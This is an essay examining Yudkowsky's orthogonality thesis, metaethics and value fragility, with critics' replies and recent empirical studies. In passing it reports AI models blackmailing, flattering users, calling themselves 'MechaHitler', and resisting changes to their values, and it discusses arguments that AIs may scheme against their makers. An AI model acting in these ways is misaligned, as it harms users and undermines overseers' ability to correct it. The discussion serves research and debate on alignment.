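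Every thought has to happen in some physical system. If a transistor outputs +3 volts when a mind agrees with an argument, somebody could build an almost identical mind with a little gray man hidden under the transistor who flips the output to −3. A universally compelling argument would have to convince this mind too, so something would have to stop the man. Yudkowsky imagines a little blue woman, never built into the system, who appears from nowhere and strangles him. Yudkowsky concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments; it is a property of minds".

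This is stronger than counting possible minds because, given any argument and any mind that accepts it, we can describe a mind that doesn't. We don't need to assume anything about how common such minds are.

The recipe works for arguments about facts as well as goals. In Yudkowsky's example, someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. One mind gives a probability of 5/7 that the next ball will be red. Another starts with different assumptions about the barrel, follows the rules of probability just as carefully, and gives 2/7.

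A pair of urns shows how this could happen. Each starts with one red ball and one white, and you put back every ball you draw. With urn A, you also add a ball of the colour you drew. After you draw four reds and one white, it holds five red balls and two white, so the chance that the next ball is red is 5/7. With urn B, you add a ball of the opposite colour. After the same draws, it holds two red balls and five white, so the chance is 2/7. Two minds, one sure it has urn A and the other sure it has urn B, can both calculate correctly and still disagree about the next ball.

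A mind that is less sure can still learn from evidence. If the white ball came last, the probability of the five draws was 1 in 30 with urn A and 1 in 144 with urn B. A mind that began by thinking the urns equally likely should now favour A by almost five to one. But a mind that began certain of urn B will stay certain, whatever it draws.

Yudkowsky argues that if you remove every assumption and every rule from a mind, you are left with a rock. This is his reply to some philosophers who would like to begin with no assumptions and persuade a perfectly empty mind. *Created Already In Motion*, posted a few days later, develops the point with a dialogue by Lewis Carroll. The Tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true then so is the conclusion. The Tortoise accepts that too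 and still doesn't draw the conclusion, so Achilles needs another premise, and so on forever. More premises can't help, because the Tortoise doesn't *do* anything with the ones he has. Yudkowsky calls what is missing a "dynamic", which is something that happens inside a mind rather than a sentence stored in it.

Acting on a belief needs a dynamic too. Suppose a mind believes that there is a toddler on the train tracks and that pulling the toddler off is "fuzzle". It won't act unless it also has a mechanism that makes it perform actions labelled "fuzzle". Telling it that doing fuzzle things is fuzzle won't help. Readers took "fuzzle" to mean "morally right", but one commenter pointed out that the mechanism fits "chosen" just as well, since a mind acts on everything it chooses, whether moral or not. So the example shows that a mind needs a built-in link between judging and acting, but not what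 makes a judgement moral.

### Being persuaded and having a reason

"Compelling" can mean that an argument makes you agree or that it gives you good reason to agree. A proof that there are infinitely many primes is still a proof even if it has no effect on a sleeping student. The example of the little gray man shows that no argument makes every mind agree, but it doesn't show that a mind that disagrees lacks a reason to agree. A philosopher could hold that a paperclip maximizer has a conclusive reason to stop but doesn't respond to it.

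No argument would persuade every possible mind to accept mathematics either. The Tortoise refuses to accept an inference in Euclid, but nobody concludes that geometry is a matter of taste. If the existence of minds that reject mathematics doesn't undermine mathematical truth, the existence of minds that reject morality doesn't by itself undermine moral truth. The post therefore doesn't refute moral realism, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that it does. He writes that whatever objectivity is, it can't depend on an argument that persuades every physically possible mind. This rules out "objective morality" as he defined it in 2001, but not weaker kinds of moral realism.

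One reader of *Created Already In Motion* objected, correctly, that having to start somewhere doesn't show that you are starting in the right place. The example of the rock shows that every mind needs a starting point, but it gives us no way to tell a good one from a bad one.

To predict what a superintelligence will do, though, we need to know which reasons would persuade it, because a reason it ignores won't protect anyone. Here the comparison with mathematics supports Yudkowsky's argument. We shouldn't expect a superintelligence to reject arithmetic, because a mind that did so would miscount its resources and build bridges that fall down. But a mind can care only about paperclips without failing at anything it is trying to do.

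### What if the claim is only about rational minds?

People who expect AIs to converge on morality usually mean intelligent, rational minds, and from their point of view most of Yudkowsky's examples are defective. The mind that is certain of urn B will predict badly if it has urn A. The mind with the gray man inside has something very like brain damage. Even if every possible argument fails to persuade some defective mind, all superintelligences might still agree on morality.

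The reply depends on what "rational" means. If it includes moral insight, we can't assume that a superintelligence would be rational, for the reason Bostrom gave in discussing Parfit's example of indifference to pain on future Tuesdays. If it means only skill at prediction and planning, Yudkowsky needs an example of a mind that plans superbly, has no defect and still ignores morality.

He and his colleague Nate Soares offer one in *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It describes someone who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. This person will work out how to make cubes efficiently and won't give up just because cubes are boring. It then describes a mind in which the same calculations control its actions directly, so that it makes cubes for their own sake. This mind needs the same skills as the person and has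 all of them. It could ace a written exam on ethics, because it can work out which action is best, but it doesn't choose its actions on that basis.

According to Arbital's reference entry *Orthogonality Thesis*, the argument would fail if wanting paperclips for their own sake required a mental defect. Perhaps such a mind could keep its goal only by being unable to notice how pointless it is, and this inability would also limit its intelligence, while a mind that made paperclips for pay would have no such limit. In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong spells out how much a critic would have to claim, including that there is some goal no efficient real-world algorithm could pursue. It is hard to see what would prevent such an algorithm, unless recognizing a moral truth can move a mind that isn't already disposed to be moved by it. The "fuzzle" example is meant to show that it can't,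 though a philosopher who accepts motivational internalism may say that a mind that isn't moved has not really made a moral judgement.

### The minds people actually build

In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky himself says that engineers don't choose minds at random from the whole space. Nobody can tell whether an arbitrary bridge will hold 30 tons, he argues, but engineers only have to design one that does. He feared that AI researchers would instead accumulate algorithms that happened to work, without understanding the result. Today's language models are closer to what he feared, since developers train them without designing their inner workings. But developers train them on human writing, which is very different from choosing a mind at random.

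Caplan called the possibility of a bad AI a "flimsy reason to worry", because humans aren't automatically nice either. He said Yudkowsky needed the premise that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". Caplan found this plausible, but only because he expected governments to build such AIs on purpose. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes a similar complaint, that people defend the bare possibility and then write as if we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motives. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues more carefully that if most final goals would lead an AI to seek power, the orthogonality thesis means we shouldn't be *extremely* confident before deployment that a very intelligent one won't.

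Arguing that bad goals are probable because the space of possible minds is large requires a way to measure that space, and the AI researcher Nora Belrose asks how anyone can choose a measure that isn't arbitrary. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

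- If you pick the two endpoints at random, it is 1/3.
- If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, it is 1/2.
- If you pick a random point inside the circle to be the chord's midpoint, it is 1/4.

"A random goal", like "a random chord" of a circle, has no definite meaning until you say how it is chosen. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) dispute the related argument that AIs will probably scheme against their makers because so many different goals would lead them to.

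A commenter on the Bertrand post replied that friendly goals make up a tiny fraction of possible goals on almost any measure, unless you deliberately add a lot of information about what humans want. The post's author answered that hardly any of the possible sets of DNA for something at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet animals with legs are everywhere because natural selection favours legs. Training also adds a lot of information about humans, though a model might use it only to imitate them.

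Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the orthogonality thesis doesn't establish how hard it is to give an AI a particular goal, and they argue separately that current training methods produce strange motives. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, another part of the supplement, they agree that human writing makes an AI likelier to care about human concepts, but say that this "doesn't help much". They compare it to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare. The odds improve enormously, but the monkeys still fail. This comparison assumes that good motives are about as hard to get as an act of *Hamlet*, which their critics deny.

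Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that the evidence supports the opposite view. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AIs behaving badly, including Claude resorting to blackmail, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and ChatGPT flattering its users. The paper says that this behaviour is rare and looks human, not alien. It also rejects the book's comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection in the network. Barnett and his co-authors therefore expect training to predict a model's values about as well as upbringing predicts a person's.

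This is a good reason to doubt that trained models are wholly alien, but a superintelligence with human motives can still be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that friendly talk from a model is weak evidence that it is friendly, because its developers trained it to talk that way. Barnett and colleagues respond that one could be just as suspicious of a coworker who brings cookies to the office. But the cases differ, because we know a lot about why people share food and nobody has modified the coworker's brain to produce that behavior.

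*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis on biological grounds. It argues that intelligence evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. If so, we may not be able to simply swap the goals of a finished mind. But this doesn't make the goals good, since a parasitic wasp's learning also serves its needs and harms the caterpillar.

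Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured the values of 23 language models in *Utility Engineering* by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. More capable models had more similar preferences. The researchers think this is probably because the models learned from overlapping data, though a believer in moral convergence would also predict it. The values the models converged on were not obviously virtuous. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were generally more averse to coercive power, but also more opposed to having their values changed.

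Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey. The advanced models clustered tightly, which the researchers attribute to developers training them to be stable and controllable. This supports the objection that real AIs come from a small region of the space of possible minds. But most models were further from their nearest country than any two countries were from each other, so that region isn't quite where humans are. The study can't show how alien the models might be in other ways, because it scores them on ten scales designed for human values, none of which would detect a desire for paperclips.

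Experiments on emergent misalignment test more directly whether a capable model's values stay the same. Researchers train a model further on a narrow task, and it begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that this happened consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Stopping the extra training early usually prevented it and preserved over 90% of the performance on the task. The effect was stronger in larger models.

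This is evidence that intelligence and values can vary independently only if a model's values change while its abilities remain intact. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the usual score can't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of capability, so a model may score badly partly because it has become worse at answering. The paper's benchmark measures capability alongside eight kinds of bad behaviour, and compares each harmful kind of training with a harmless one.

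## What "right" refers to, and why a superintelligence need not care

In a series of posts in July and August 2008, Yudkowsky argued that things can really be right or wrong even if no argument persuades every possible mind. The posts are about metaethics, the attempt to understand what moral thought and talk presuppose (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Metaethics*). Yudkowsky holds that "right" names one particular standard and that some acts really do meet it, but that a mind can know everything about this standard without caring about it.

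### What the word stands for

In *The Meaning of Right*, from 29 July 2008, Yudkowsky starts with a train heading for a child on the tracks. If you should save the child, you should flip the switch that stops the train. If a string flips the switch, you should pull the string, and if a button pulls the string, you should press the button. Value passes backward from results to their causes. A simple planning program works similarly. It finds a plan by searching forward from its possible actions, marking the situations it could reach, and backward from its goals, marking whatever leads to them, until the two sets of marks meet.

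In a machine built only to save children, the backward mark means "leads to the child living". Yudkowsky thinks the human "should" is the same kind of mark, but it traces back from a huge number of things, including survival, happiness, justice and people's control over their own lives. This standard also includes the moral arguments that would change our minds if we heard them, so our present opinions only approximate it. Nobody could write it all down, just as nobody could list their own neurons.

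Yudkowsky argues that rightness is something we compute and can get wrong, so it isn't only in our heads. As an analogy, he imagines people whose brains automatically label every group of objects with its remainder after division by five. Seventeen objects look "2-ish" to them, just as two objects do. These people are mistaken if they think 2-ishness is a physical property like electric charge, but seventeen objects really are 2-ish and not 3-ish, whatever anyone thinks.

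The standard Yudkowsky calls "right" doesn't change when our desires do. Suppose someone slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. He says killing would still be wrong, because what is right depends on whether anyone gets killed and whether people are happy, not on what he will want after the pill. If "right" meant "whatever I want", the pill would make killing right. In programmers' terms, "right" is a function whose only input is the situation, with no second input for the person judging. He admits that he might kill people after taking the pill, but then something other than morality would be controlling him.

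Some choices depend on what you like. In a comment on *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good* (2008), Yudkowsky identifies these by asking whether a change in your preferences would change what is right for you to do. If you came to prefer almonds to walnuts, it would be right for you to switch from rocky road ice cream to praline, but coming to enjoy murder would not make it right for you to start murdering.

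The philosopher G. E. Moore argued that for any proposed definition of "good", we can still sensibly ask whether the things that fit it are good. Yudkowsky replies that asking why happiness is good is like asking why 4 = 4, since happiness is already part of what the word stands for. It feels like a real question because we can't inspect the standard we are using. This explains how a correct definition could seem open to doubt, but it doesn't show that his is correct, since anyone with a complicated enough definition could say the same.

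### The pebble-sorters

In *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, posted on 10 August 2008, Yudkowsky imagines a species that cares only about making correct heaps of pebbles. The Pebblesorters can't say what makes a heap correct, though a reader may notice that the correct heaps contain a prime number of pebbles. Their early heaps had 23 or 29 pebbles. Three thousand years ago, the Great Leader Biko declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built many more. Over the centuries, educated Pebblesorters came to reject 91, which is 7 × 13, and people scattered the heaps. Much later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. A philosopher ended it by putting a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19, having found that 19 × 103 = 1,957.

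Some philosophers, the Heap Relativists, infer from this disagreement that 91 merely went out of fashion. They are wrong, because Biko's followers wanted correct heaps and were mistaken about which heaps were correct. Yudkowsky thinks people who defended slavery made a similar moral mistake.

The Pebblesorters are about to build an AI. The Relativists warn that it might favour heaps of 8, but nearly everyone else finds this absurd, because smarter creatures have always made better heaps. Fish make none, and the Pebblesorters' nearest relatives, the Pebpanzees, make heaps of 2 or 3 and occasionally an incorrect heap of 9. They think that even if Biko had built an AI to make as many heaps of 91 as possible, it would eventually have seen its mistake and rewritten itself to prefer 101 or 103.

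But Biko's AI would not be making a mistake. His followers built heaps of 91 because they thought those heaps were correct, so learning that 91 = 7 × 13 would make them stop. An AI whose final goal was to build heaps of 91 could learn the same fact and keep building them, because it never wanted the heaps to be correct.

A commenter on *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* objected that a superintelligence would easily see that the Pebblesorters care about primes, so if they told it to make "correct" heaps, it would never make one of 8. Another reader replied that you can see that 8 is incorrect too, but you aren't going to devote your life to sorting pebbles. The objection holds for an AI that already wants to do what the Pebblesorters mean by "correct", since intelligence would help it find out what they mean. But its builders would have to make it want that, and the Pebblesorters are just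 throwing algorithms together.

One weakness of the parable is that its readers already think prime heaps are pointless. A moral realist can say that the two cases are different because suffering matters and primes don't. The Pebblesorters are clearly wrong to be confident that any intelligent mind would agree with them, but our own confidence could still have a better basis.

### From knowing to caring

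Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maximizer could know exactly what is right. It could predict our moral judgements, find our mistakes in them and come up with arguments that would convince us. It could make paperclips without believing that they are good. It would know that killing people is wrong much as you know that 91 is not prime. But it would have no more reason to act on this knowledge than you have to scatter a heap of 91 pebbles.

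So Yudkowsky can accept that moral truths exist and that a superintelligence would discover them, but he denies that it would therefore act on them. The distinction between knowing what is good and caring about it also applies to people. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers both whether people with power would come to understand accurately what makes the future good and whether they would be significantly motivated to pursue it.

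Motivational internalists think moral judgment and motivation are more closely connected. The philosopher Michael Smith gave an influential argument for this in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. Suppose you convince a friend that she should vote for a different party. If she is a good person, she will now want to vote for it. Smith explains this by saying that anyone who judges an act right is motivated to do it, unless she is practically irrational. He thinks that if her new motive came instead from a general desire to do whatever is right, she would be making a fetish of morality, because she would care more about rightness itself than about the people her vote would help.

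This may be a good account of good people, but it offers little protection from a paperclip maximizer. If the machine's knowledge of what is right counts as moral judgement, then on Smith's view the machine is practically irrational, but this irrationality doesn't make it produce fewer paperclips. If moral judgement requires some motive, then the machine makes no moral judgements, but it can still predict us and plan around us without them.

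Some moral realists hold that moral reasons bind every rational agent. In the comments on Yudkowsky's posts, the philosopher Richard Chappell argued that being reasonable is part of being intelligent, so a machine that wanted only to make pencils would not really be intelligent, however well it planned. He compared it to a mind that expects the future to be unlike the past, which we would call unreasonable even if it reasoned consistently from its odd assumptions. He concluded that good thinking requires more than consistency and skill at reaching goals, and he supposed that its standards include moral ones. He took facts about what is reasonable to be basic, since explanations have to stop somewhere.

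Chappell is right that the word "intelligent" already implies a standard of good thinking. But a mind that rejected arithmetic, or expected the future to be unlike the past, would fail at almost everything it tried, and the pencil maximizer would not. It would therefore be just as dangerous whether or not we called it intelligent.

### Is this relativism?

The commenter Roko complained that Yudkowsky's theory defines about six billion rightnesses, one for each person alive. Yudkowsky answered, "My metaethics is real and objective, just not universal." Roko thought Yudkowsky had merely written down his own feelings and called them objective.

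Chappell made the objection more precise. Bob says that abortion is wrong, and Sally says that it isn't. If Bob means that his standard forbids it and Sally means that hers allows it, both can be right, and they don't disagree. But they obviously do disagree. Chappell argued that a theory of morality must at least allow people to contradict each other, and concluded that Yudkowsky's theory isn't about morality. Philosophers have more often used disagreement to attack moral realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who concluded from people's conflicting opinions that nothing is good or bad by nature.

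Yudkowsky replied on 10 August that Bob's standard is something like a short computer program with a very long output that Bob has never seen, rather than a list of his opinions. Bob may be wrong about what a fetus is aware of, or may never have heard the best argument against his view. His religious upbringing may still sway him even though he has decided that it shouldn't. Sally can point out any of these mistakes, and the two of them really disagree as long as they are both trying to work out the same thing. Yudkowsky thinks humans usually are, because they have so much psychology in common. A paperclip maximizer and a pencil maximizer, by contrast, do different things but have nothing to argue about.

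This reply deals with most ordinary moral disputes, but not with two people who would still differ after hearing every fact and argument. Chappell thinks they would still disagree about what is right, whereas Yudkowsky has to say that they mean different things by "right". Chappell later suggested that the theory moves relativism to another level. On this reading, a speaker's values are not part of what "right" means, but they determine which meaning the word has when that speaker uses it. Someone with a killer's values would speak a slightly different language, in which "murder is right" would be true.

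The view that each speaker can be right in their own language is a form of relativism that many realists will find hard to accept. But it doesn't help the case for a benevolent superintelligence. If even humans may mean different things by "right", there is less reason to expect a machine to end up with our values.

Many readers found the theory hard to follow, and ChrisHallquist (2013) asked why in *Why didn't people (apparently?) understand the metaethics sequence?* The most popular answer came from a commenter, Ishaan, who thought people couldn't see how morality could be non-arbitrary if no argument for it persuades every mind. Ishaan considered the problem purely verbal. Many people use "good" for whatever an agent values, so they expect a paperclip maximizer to think paperclips are good, but Yudkowsky uses it for one particular set of values, which the machine ignores. Another commenter,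 Tyrrell McAllister, warned against defining "good" as whatever humans would want after enough thought. That definition suggests that other things would be good if humans were different, which Yudkowsky denies in the example of the pill.

Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, had a more serious complaint, which clearer terms wouldn't fix. He agreed that something like moral realism is possible in a purely physical universe, but Yudkowsky also seemed to think it was true. It could be true, for example, if people's values would strongly converge as they learned more and removed contradictions, but Muehlhauser found no real argument that they would.

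### From "need not be good" to "will not be good"

The argument so far shows only that a superintelligence might not care about what is right. In *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), Yudkowsky makes the much stronger claim that a future not shaped by detailed human values "will contain almost nothing of worth".

Yudkowsky imagines minds that share nearly all our values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another might care about the *feeling* of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not about doing either. A third might make real discoveries but have no consciousness, so nobody would enjoy them. He isn't sure the third is possible. He thinks there is more than one value whose loss alone would be disastrous, but not that this is true of every value.

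Yudkowsky argues that a mind can succeed without getting bored. Trying new things is useful only up to a point, so a mind with a fixed goal should explore until further searching is no longer worthwhile, and then keep doing the best thing it has found. Humans differ in that they want some novelty for its own sake.

Yudkowsky would welcome a future full of strange beings unlike us, with pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. But he thinks the wish for a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, and a paperclip maximizer has no reason to satisfy it. In a short 2011 paper, he addressed people who propose a simple goal for an AI, or who think we needn't constrain it at all. He recommended that an AI learn human values in detail and use them as a starting point for further reflection.

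The step from "need not care" to "will not care" assumes, first, that human values have no simple core. Arbital's *Complexity of value* cites the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things worth having for their own sake, which nobody seems able to reduce to a page of computer code. The entry concedes that the question can't be settled without a more definite metaethics. If everything on the list were good for one simple reason, a short description might be enough.

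Yudkowsky's argument also depends on some values working more like factors in a product than like items in a sum. Suppose a good future has ten ingredients, each scored from 0 to 1, and an AI provides nine of them perfectly and the tenth not at all. The future's value is 0.9 if we average the scores, but 0 if we multiply them. Consciousness looks like a factor, because there is no joy unless someone feels it, while a sense of humour looks more like an item in a sum.

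Even if the ingredients are multiplied together, the result is near zero only if the missing one nearly disappears. An AI that wants as much as possible of other things may well remove it, since any resources left for it could go towards those things instead. An AI that would be satisfied with a single paperclip, or that cared a little about what people want, might leave us plenty of resources.

Yudkowsky himself suggests that a few values might matter a great deal. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as three qualities, and says that losing any one of them would remove most of the future's expected value. But he adds that if aliens had evolved just these few, we might want to be their friends. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a worthwhile future needs human values in detail.

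The largest assumption is about where an AI's goals come from. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* argues that a "random" AI is highly unlikely to maximize human values, because they have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest program that specifies them is long. If that program were only 100 bits long, a string of 100 random bits would match it about once in 10^30 tries. But developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, and although the fragility of human values makes a near miss harmful, we can't infer from it how often developers will miss.

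### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky didn't expect programmers to write out the whole of human value. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he had already described an alternative in which an AI works out what people would want if they understood more. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A does what he says without helping him. Yudkowsky extends this idea to humanity, asking what we would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we want to be.

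The AI would act only where these improved wishes agreed. It would consider how strong and clear each wish was, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. For example, if our far wiser future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, the AI shouldn't make us fill our lives with cheesecake, but it might stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

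Roko doubted that any such procedure could produce a morality everyone would accept, and preferred to start from "rational western values". Yudkowsky replied that the purpose was to avoid, as far as possible, taking over the world or being "a jerk", not to reach universal agreement.

The proposal doesn't require everyone's values to converge, but it achieves little if they don't. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave a question open, call a programmer or shut down when people's wishes were too chaotic to predict. The proposal also does nothing to make an AI care about our wishes. He thought choosing a good goal was easier than designing an AI that would keep the goal its makers intended and not wipe us out. He warned that an AI that learned to make humans smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces.
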